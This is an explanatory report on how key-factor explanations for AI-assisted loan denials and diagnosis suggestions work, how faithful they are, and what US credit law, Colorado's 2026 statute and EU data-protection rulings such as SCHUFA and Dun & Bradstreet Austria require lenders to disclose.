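# Explaining AI-assisted loan denials and diagnosis suggestions: what the rules require and how far key factors let people check the reasoning

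## What a key-factor explanation is and who uses it

A key-factor explanation is a short list of the inputs that influenced a computer system's output in a particular case. American lenders have had to give reasons of this kind to the people they refuse since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning, and a similar list can accompany a diagnosis suggested by software. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses the term "feature-highlighting explanations" for explanations that show the reader a few inputs and deliberately leave out the rest. A model may use far more inputs than anyone would want to read about, but leaving some out means the list only partly explains the system's output.

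In the first of two invented cases, a woman applies to a bank for a $12,000 car loan. The bank's scoring model is a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers. It calculates a score from facts about her, such as missed payments, the share of her card limits in use, time in her current job and income. She scores 596, below the bank's cutoff of 620, so the system recommends refusal. An underwriter looks over the file, agrees, and sends her a letter with three reasons: missed payments, high card balances and short time in current job.

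In the other case, a clinician in an emergency department sees a man with a cough. Software analyzes his chest X-ray, vital signs and blood results, then displays "probable pneumonia" and the three findings behind it: a shadow in the lower right lung, a temperature of 38.9 °C and a raised white cell count. This software also calculates a score (an estimated probability) and displays the suggestion when the score is above a cutoff, though the clinician may not see the score or the cutoff.

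The items on both lists are key factors, which are inputs, or groups of related inputs, named as having influenced the output in a particular case. The underwriter and the clinician are operators, the people who receive a recommendation and decide what to do with it. Reviewers examine cases later or in bulk, like the bank's compliance officer who checks a thousand of last year's refusals.

### Four questions inside one "why"

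*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on social science, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. But someone who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want any of several things. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems. Liao and collaborators drew the questions from interviews with 20 designers and sorted them into nine categories. Four of these questions matter most for loan letters and diagnostic screens.

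| Question | An answer in the loan case | Does a key-factor list answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved this output? | Missed payments, card balances, time in job | Yes |
| What change would have reversed it? | Lower balances together with a longer time in the job | Not by itself |
| How does the system work in general? | The points for every possible value of every input, and the cutoff | No |
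| What computation took place inside it? | Each step from her inputs to 596 | No |

Knowing what moved a score is different from knowing what would reverse the decision. Suppose the bank's model adds up points, and the applicant is compared with a reference profile, here a typical approved borrower who scores 667. She loses 40 points for missed payments, 22 for card balances and 9 for time in job, so she scores 596, which is 24 points short of the cutoff. If she brings her card balances down to the reference borrower's level, which she might manage this month, she gains 22 points and is still refused with 618. If she also matches the reference borrower's time in job, she gains another 9 points and passes with 627. The letter lists the three factors in order of points lost, but she could not work out from it how many points each change would gain or whether it would get her approved.

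A counterfactual explanation states the change that would have produced approval. Barocas and colleagues compare its typical wording with that of a principal reason, the US legal term for a main ground of refusal. A lender's principal reason might read "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", while the counterfactual would be "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". In their account, the methods that US regulators suggest for finding principal reasons pick out the inputs on which an applicant falls furthest short, while counterfactuals pick out near misses. Usage is inconsistent, though. *Questioning the AI* (2020), the study behind the question bank, counts counterfactuals as answers to "why" and "why not" as well as to "how to be that".

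A list for one person also shows little about the system in general. If the bank's model deducts 60 points for a past bankruptcy, that rule won't appear in this applicant's letter, because she has never been bankrupt. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish outcome-based explanations, which explain how particular inputs led to a particular output, from logic-based ones, which describe some or all of the system's rules. Key-factor lists are outcome-based.

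A model that adds points has no hidden steps, because the sum is the computation. Researchers need quite different tools to see the internal steps of a large neural network. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper on language models, follows individual steps through a "replacement model", in which a more readable component is trained to imitate part of the original and takes its place. Even this method relies on an approximation of the original model. A key-factor list only relates a model's inputs to its outputs, so two models that compute in different ways can yield the same list.

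Even the question that the list does answer is ambiguous. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a selection of inputs can be read as claiming either that the output depended on those inputs or that they were enough to produce it. Without the missed payments, the applicant would score 636 and be approved, so the refusal did depend on them. But if the reference borrower had the same missed payments and nothing else changed, he would score 627 and still get his loan, so they were not enough to produce a refusal. "The missed payments caused the refusal" is therefore true on the first reading and false on the second, even when every number in the model is known. Shanklin and colleagues argue that only the purpose of the explanation can settle which reading applies.

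### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior in the case explained, while plausibility is how right it sounds to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing the two and argued that this was dangerous.

In the example of the man with the cough, the software might have responded mostly to signs that the image came from a portable X-ray machine, which staff wheel to patients too ill to walk to the scanner. If so, a screen listing the shadow, the fever and the white cell count would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful screen would list "portable X-ray machine". The clinician would think this absurd, but it would help her far more, because it would give her a reason to set the suggestion aside.

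An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful without anyone intending to mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's decision. The component learns what human explanations look like, but nothing in its training guarantees that its text matches what led to the decision.

Readers also can't catch the problem by judging the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking clinicians in a survey whether the lists seem sensible measures only plausibility. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility varies with the user's knowledge and biases, so the survey results hold only for the people surveyed.

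Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a contrived example in which software highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. People would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

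Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any short list of factors leaves information out, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, perhaps for some kinds of case and not others. Answering that requires a measure of faithfulness, but researchers have not agreed on one, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. Anyone who has the table of points for the bank's points-adding model can check the letter by subtraction, whereas checking an explanation of a complex model takes research.

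### Grounds and justification

A model's grounds are what its output depended on, and a justification shows that those grounds are good. A perfectly faithful list of key factors gives the grounds but does not justify them.

Selbst and Barocas retell a case in which Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the hospital records was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came in earlier, and received faster and more focused treatment from staff who considered them high-risk. A list with the entry "asthma: lowers risk" would be entirely faithful to such a model, but it would be dangerous to send an asthmatic patient home for that reason.

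Doctors can spot that error at once, but they do it with medical knowledge that appears nowhere on the list. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition, without acknowledging it, to judge whether the listed factors justify a decision, and that intuition fails where machine learning is most valuable, on real patterns that nobody expected. Suppose the bank's model takes off points for applications that arrive between two and four in the morning. The rule is easy to state, and a faithful letter would include "time of application", but that doesn't show whether the time is a good reason to refuse a loan. It may predict default very well. It may also be a proxy, an input that carries information about something else, such as night-shift work or illness. To find out, someone has to look at how the bank built the model, which data it used and which alternatives it rejected, so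 Selbst and Barocas want developers to document those choices.

So a key-factor list does not fully provide what people hope for. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. A key-factor list gives them something to assess, and it can put some pressure on developers before anyone complains. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) cites an officer of one lender who thought the duty to give reasons made developers ask whether they were comfortable telling the world that they relied on each variable. This pressure works only if the denial letters give the real reasons.

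### Three readers

The **applicant** wants to know whether the bank has its facts right and, if it has, what to do before she applies again. Suppose the missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name. If the letter lists "missed payments", she has a reason to check her credit file, and correcting that error alone would raise her score to 636 and get her approved. A letter that gave only the counterfactual (lower balances and a longer time in the job) would be true but would give her no reason to check. If the payments are hers, the counterfactual is more useful than the list of factors. She may also ask, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes, whether the bank is treating her fairly, and a list of factors about her alone cannot show that.

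A patient seldom applies again, as a rejected loan applicant might, but he can notice if the temperature on the screen came from someone else's chart. If the software predicts a future illness, he may want to know what would lower the risk.

The **operator** has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. A list of key factors helps most when she has information that the system lacked. If the man lost part of his right lung to surgery years ago, the shadow may be a scar, and a clinician who sees "shadow in the lower right lung" on the list knows which part of the suggestion to discount. She also needs facts that these lists don't contain, especially how often the software is wrong about patients like this one. Liao and Varshney's question bank has separate categories for performance and training data, and they note that a doctor wants an overview when she starts using a system and details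 of a single case when she treats a patient.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes operators who approve every output before anyone acts on it from operators who monitor a running system and can stop it. A list of key factors for each case suits an underwriter who signs every refusal. Someone who monitors thousands of automatic decisions needs to see patterns across them.

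The **reviewer** has to establish whether decisions were lawful, and needs explanations to be faithful more than any other user does. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful notice could give an innocuous reason when the refusal was actually based on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A list that is merely plausible doesn't help the reviewer and may do harm, because it gives them no reason to investigate further. One faithful list is not enough, because unlawful treatment may show only when the reviewer compares many applicants. O'Shaughnessy describes guidance in which the US Federal Reserve asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models, meaning criticism from independent staff with the expertise to find faults and the standing to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve also warned against relying on any single statistical test, and O'Shaughnessy thinks the same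 caution suits explanation techniques.

People also move between these roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study in which participants took different viewpoints at different times, including those of roles other than their own. An underwriter who has to defend a refusal on the telephone, for example, needs an explanation suited to the applicant. She may well not have one. *Information That Matters* (2024) found that research had barely explored what expert users and affected people want to know, and that explanations rarely met their needs. Liao and Varshney point out that developers built many of the methods to inspect their own models. A ranking of factors that helps a programmer find a faulty column of data may do little for someone applying for a car loan.

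## What US law requires when credit is denied

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, along with the duty to explain a refusal. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. Section 1002.9 covers notices, and official comments explain how lenders should apply it.

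The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), guidance the agency has since withdrawn, cites court rulings and a Senate report to explain why lenders must give reasons for denying credit. A lender that knows it must explain a denial is less likely to discriminate. An applicant who knows the reasons can improve her finances or correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

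### Thirty days to send a notice

The duty applies to any "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, so the 30 days may start well after the applicant fills in the form. The lender also has 30 days to give notice after it takes adverse action on an existing account or an incomplete application. If the lender makes a counteroffer, such as $8,000 instead of the $12,000 requested, and the applicant does not accept it, the lender has 90 days from the counteroffer to give notice.

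Missing paperwork is a valid reason for refusal only if the applicant could supply it and the lender can't decide without it. A lender that has enough data to decide and refuses on other grounds must state those grounds, even if a form is missing.

The notice must be in writing. It contains the decision, the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. The lender must also either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender has 30 days to answer.

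That choice can delay the reasons by months. If her application is complete on 2 March, the bank can send its refusal on 1 April. She can ask for the reasons as late as 31 May and receive them on 30 June, 120 days after the bank had everything it needed. The bank doesn't have to give her the reasons unless she asks. It may give them orally, but it must then tell her that she can have them confirmed in writing.

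The rules are lighter for some lenders and for loans to businesses. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give the notice and the reasons orally. A business with revenue of up to $1 million has much the same rights as a consumer, though the lender may announce the refusal orally. Larger businesses get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing within 60 days.

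Car buyers often apply through a dealer, who may send the application to several lenders. Every lender that refuses the buyer must notify her, unless she accepts another lender's offer. The dealer can send one letter for all of them, but if it gives reasons, it must show which lenders relied on each one.

### What counts as a reason

Section 1002.9 requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot meet this requirement by saying that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, even if that is true. "You scored 596 and needed 620" gives the applicant the result of a calculation but none of the facts used in it, so she could not spot an error in them.

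The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out what the lender must write instead. The first four of its nine comments on this paragraph deal with the wording of the list.

Under comment 1, lenders don't have to give a specific number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Under comment 2, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not comply.

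Under Comment 3, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. She can probably guess how time in a job counted against her. She would have more trouble with "age of automobile", the commentary's example of an unexpected factor, because she couldn't tell whether the lender objected to an old car or a new one.

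That example comes from comment 4, which applies to credit scoring systems. The reasons a lender gives must relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. It must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

Comments 1 and 4 can conflict. If six factors each took a similar number of points off an applicant's score, a list of four would be easier to read but might omit a principal reason. Neither the section nor its comments define how much a factor must contribute to be "principal". The remark about four reasons is advice about usefulness, so it is a weak justification for a lender to omit a fifth factor that mattered as much as the fourth.

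Three other comments deal with who or what made the decision. When a person decides without a score, comment 6 requires the reasons to relate to the items in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. When a lender uses both a score and a person's judgment, comment 7 requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an underwriter then refuses the loan, the lender must give the underwriter's reasons, even if the model scored the same facts. Some lenders have a gray band, a range of scores that leads to neither approval nor refusal. If an underwriter refuses an applicant in that band, the reasons must come from both the model and the underwriter.

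The reasons for refusing the woman who scored 596 come from the model if her bank refuses everyone who scores below 620 and the underwriter only confirms the refusal. If the underwriter could have approved her but decided against it after weighing the file, her case looks more like one in the gray band, and a list of reasons computed from the model alone may be incomplete.

Comment 8 covers automatic refusals. For example, when a lender turns down anyone with a bankruptcy on record, regardless of the rest of the file, the denial letter must name the bankruptcy.

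### Two ways to pick the reasons

A scoring model may take points off for a dozen factors, so the lender needs a way to choose which ones to report. Comment 5 gives two acceptable methods. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either one.

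The two methods can produce different letters. Suppose the bank's model has four factors, and the invented applicant's points compare with the averages as follows.

| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above 620 | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 110 | 120 | 10 | 138 | 28 |
| Card balances | 128 | 140 | 12 | 139 | 11 |
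| Time in current job | 151 | 158 | 7 | 149 | None |
| Income | 207 | 206 | None | 203 | None |
| Total | 596 | 624 | 28 | 629 | 33 |

Her largest shortfall compared with people who barely passed is in card balances, followed by missed payments and time in her job. If she is compared with all applicants instead, missed payments come first by a wide margin, and time in her job drops off the list because she has been in her job slightly longer than the average applicant. In this example, people who barely passed tended to have missed payments too, but made up for them with longer employment. Her payment record therefore looks less unusual next to theirs, and her job history looks worse.

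Both letters would be accurate, and both would be based on the same model. They differ because they use different reference profiles, and section 1002.9 does not require the bank to tell her which profile it used, how large each shortfall was, or what would get her approved. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, which is true of a traditional scorecard but not of many machine-learning models.

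### A second list for the credit score

Lenders often buy a credit score as well as calculating their own. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relied on outside information, such as a credit report, to disclose that. If the lender used a credit score in the decision, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

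Under the FCRA, key factors are the things that lowered a person's credit score, listed in order of their effect on it. This is narrower than the general sense of the term. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), another guidance document the agency later withdrew, quotes this definition and notes that the FCRA's notice duties extend beyond lenders. An employer, landlord or insurer that acts against someone because of a consumer report must also give notice. The comments to Regulation B do not require principal reasons to be listed in order of their effect.

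Under Comment 9, one list cannot replace the other. Suppose a credit bureau calculates a score entirely from the applicant's credit file, and the bank feeds this score into its own model together with her income and employment. The bureau's key factors might be late payments and high balances. If the bank refused her mainly for her short time in her job, the bureau's list would correctly explain its score but omit the main reason for the refusal. If the bank refused her because her credit report showed overdue debts, ECOA requires it to give those debts as the reason, not just say that it used a credit report.

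### When "insufficient income" is the wrong reason

A question to the American Bankers Association (ABA), the banks' trade group, shows how easily a familiar phrase can give an inaccurate reason for a denial. In ABA Banking Journal's July *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank had refused a home loan to an applicant who was not a permanent US resident. The applicant had a strong credit score, stable employment and consistent income, but the bank was not sure the income would continue. It asked whether it should write "insufficient income" on the notice.

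The question came soon after the CFPB issued a statement on immigration status on 5 June 2026. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the agency told lenders that they may, and sometimes must, consider immigration status when it bears on a borrower's future income.

The ABA answered that "insufficient income" would be inaccurate because the applicant earned enough. It suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. An applicant who is told "insufficient income" might look for a better-paid job or ask for a smaller loan, neither of which would resolve the bank's doubt. With the suggested wording, they might send evidence that their job and right to work will last.

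The ABA also advised against writing "immigration status" if that was not the actual reason. This part of the answer is less convincing. If the underwriter's doubts came from the applicant's residency papers, the underwriter had reviewed those papers, and comment 6 ties the reasons to the items reviewed. The ABA adds that the phrase might lead the applicant to suspect unlawful discrimination. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the letter is accurate.

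In a 2023 circular, the CFPB took a stricter view of a similar case. If an algorithm led a lender to refuse credit because of the applicant's profession, the agency thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession affected future earnings. That reasoning would cast some doubt on the ABA's wording, which describes the bank's worry but leaves out the fact that caused it. The ABA's column is guidance for its members and carries a note that it does not replace legal advice, so a court or regulator could disagree with it.

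### What the withdrawn circulars leave behind

The two circulars were the CFPB's most direct statements on explaining decisions made with complex models. In the 2022 circular, the agency said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The duty is the same whatever technology the lender uses, and a lender cannot defend itself by claiming not to understand its own model. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model makes it impossible to give accurate reasons.

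In a footnote, the CFPB addressed post-hoc explanation methods, which lenders use to get around this problem by working out reasons after a model has produced its output. The CFPB said these explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that validation may be impossible for less interpretable models.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the closest reason when none of them fits. A lender can instead change the form or write its own reason under "other". The agency also wanted more detail when a lender uses unusual data. If a card company cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the company might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

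CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, with a withdrawal date of 12 May 2025. The circulars never had the force of law. The 2023 circular is, by its own description, a general statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on outside parties. But their main conclusions rest on passages that are still in the regulation and its comments, including the requirement to describe the factors accurately and the ban on omitting a principal reason. The rule against ticking the closest item comes from a comment on the sample forms. Under that comment, for example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

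Lenders and applicants no longer have the CFPB's own guidance on how these rules apply to machine learning. The comments make no exception for complex models, so a lender that gives an inaccurate list of reasons still seems to be in breach, whether the error came from a clerk or from an explanation method. The duty to be accurate therefore seems to imply a duty to check the method. But the regulation doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be, and the footnote that came closest to addressing this is no longer CFPB guidance. State attorneys general, state regulators and the federal banking agencies also enforce consumer financial law, according to the 2023 circular.

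### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

In April 2026 the CFPB changed a different part of Regulation B. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact, which the regulation had recognized since 1977 as the "effects test", effective 21 July. Under this legal theory, a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because it falls much harder on a protected group and has no adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

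The CFPB bases its argument on the text of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed grounds but, in the agency's reading, doesn't mention effects. The agency acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s supported an effects test, but according to National Law Review, it no longer considers that history enough to create liability. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never decided whether ECOA allows them.

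The rule did not change the duty to give reasons. It revised sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and some of the comments, but not section 1002.9. One revised comment restates that a lender must still notify an applicant under section 1002.9 if it turns her down for a special credit program because she does not meet the eligibility requirements.

The change affects what a reviewer can do with the reasons. For the model that deducts points for applications sent in the small hours, the bank's letters would have to list "time of application" whenever that was a principal reason. Suppose a reviewer reads a thousand of these letters and finds that the factor mostly hurts night-shift workers, who in this bank's area mostly belong to one ethnic group. Under the old text, that pattern could have started a claim against the bank without proof of intent. The new comment 6(a)-2 covers a neutral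 factor only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. The letters can't show why the bank chose to use the factor.

Other laws may still apply to such a case. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the law firm Ballard Spahr reports that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

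Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. Perera (2026) reported on 12 November, in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, that the CFPB had urged the judge to uphold the rule, arguing that the plaintiffs mostly disagree with its policy.

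The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA. They also argue that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it (Legal 500, 2026, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*). The rule remained in force in November. It did not amend section 1002.9, so lenders will owe applicants the same statement of reasons whichever side wins.

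### Colorado adds correction and human review

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 gives people more ways to act on an explanation. It replaced the state's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. The law applies when automated decision-making technology materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about lending. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Those rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to National Law Review (2026).

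A company has to tell consumers that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against them, it has 30 days to tell them more. In Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, an adverse outcome includes a decision that denies someone a service or materially restricts access to it. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* lists what the later notice must contain:

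- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part that the technology played in it
- a simple way to ask for more information about the technology and the data it used
- an explanation of the rights to correct data and to have a person review the decision.

The Colorado notice overlaps only partly with the federal one. Section 1002.9 requires the lender to give principal reasons but not to mention that software was involved. Brightmine's list includes the software's role but has no separate item for principal reasons. Lenders may use their ECOA and FCRA notices to comply with the Colorado law if those notices contain everything Colorado requires, but an ordinary federal letter listing three reasons probably doesn't.

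Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) explains that Colorado consumers can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected, but can't have opinions, predictions or scores corrected. If the missed payments in the car loan case belong to a stranger with the same name, a Colorado applicant could have them removed. She couldn't demand that the bank correct the score of 596, so she would have to ask it to reconsider the decision with the right data.

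She can ask for "meaningful human review" as part of that reconsideration, but the company has to provide it only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Under the November rules, the factors include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of a review, its technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines has to support its decision with specific evidence. This limits the exception somewhat, since a lender could otherwise refuse almost any review of a small loan by calling it too expensive.

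Colorado's attorney general enforces the law, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review reports that a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement while litigation continues. Lenders therefore have to prepare for duties that the state may not be able to enforce at first.

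## What European law requires

A borrower in the European Union can draw on three laws when a bank refuses her a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly everyone who handles personal data, including hospitals and banks. A new Consumer Credit Directive took effect on 20 November 2026. The AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use certain AI systems, but those that matter most for loans and diagnoses start in December 2027 and August 2028.

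### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, treats this right as a ban, so an organization can break it even if nobody objects.

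There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case with safeguards.

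Article 15 lets people ask an organization what data it holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 and, if so, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People have to request this information under Article 15, whereas Regulation B requires US lenders to send their reasons, or at least an offer to provide them, without being asked.

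Both articles contain a word that could make them ineffective, depending on how it is interpreted. If any human signature meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, the applicant would lose her explanation because the underwriter agreed with the score of 596. If a vague description of a scoring method counted as "meaningful", she would learn little from it.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

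SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses how that group behaved to calculate a score for how likely the person is to repay. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

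SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who sided with SCHUFA in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

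The CJEU held that it is. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court took them in turn:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, which nobody disputed.
- The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

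The court therefore considered whether SCHUFA produced the score automatically and how the score affected the bank's decision. On this reasoning, Article 22 would still apply to the score even if a loan officer read every file, as long as a low score almost always led to refusal.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell OQ about the logic behind its score, and the bank couldn't either, because it generally doesn't have that information.

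The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the score counts as a decision because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding. If a bank uses a credit bureau's score as only one input to its own model, the bureau could argue that its score did not determine the outcome.

The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA had acted lawfully. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's provision on scoring could authorize SCHUFA's work, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

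The woman with the score of 596 is in a slightly different position because her bank calculates the score itself. If its underwriters refuse almost everyone below 620, the same reasoning suggests that the score counts as the decision, even if an underwriter signs the letter. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker here because the bank has the model and could explain it. In SCHUFA, a separate company calculated the score, so applying the ruling to her case would extend it beyond what the court held.

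### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret.

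The agency had told CK very little about her score, explaining that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found this insufficient, and its ruling became final. The city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since. CK challenged the refusal before Vienna's administrative court.

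That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

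CK had reason to check the information she received. It showed her to have very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens when it contains trade secrets.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognized a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. It reasoned that Article 15(1)(h) is meant to let people use their rights to comment on a decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. The organization must concisely and intelligibly explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used.

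The court ruled that sending someone a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step of the computation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But an organization can't use complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The CFPB took a similar position in its withdrawn 2022 circular.

The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which on its own could leave the woman who scored 596 unaware of an error in her payment record. The rest of Article 15 entitles her to the data itself, where she could spot the error.

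A bare list of key factors may not satisfy the ruling. A loan applicant who reads "missed payments, card balances, time in job" learns which inputs moved her score, but not how the bank used them or whether it used other data that mattered less. The court did not prescribe a format, but a list that also gave the direction and rough size of each effect, and the other data used, would come closer.

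The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. An explanation that describes some other procedure does not comply, however sensible it sounds. The court held that the agency had to explain why CK's actual profile differed from the result it had given her. But the court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must receive enough information to test the explanation herself. It pointed her to the right of access for checking her data. A person can therefore be entitled to a faithful explanation but unable to tell whether she got one, which leaves regulators and courts to check it.

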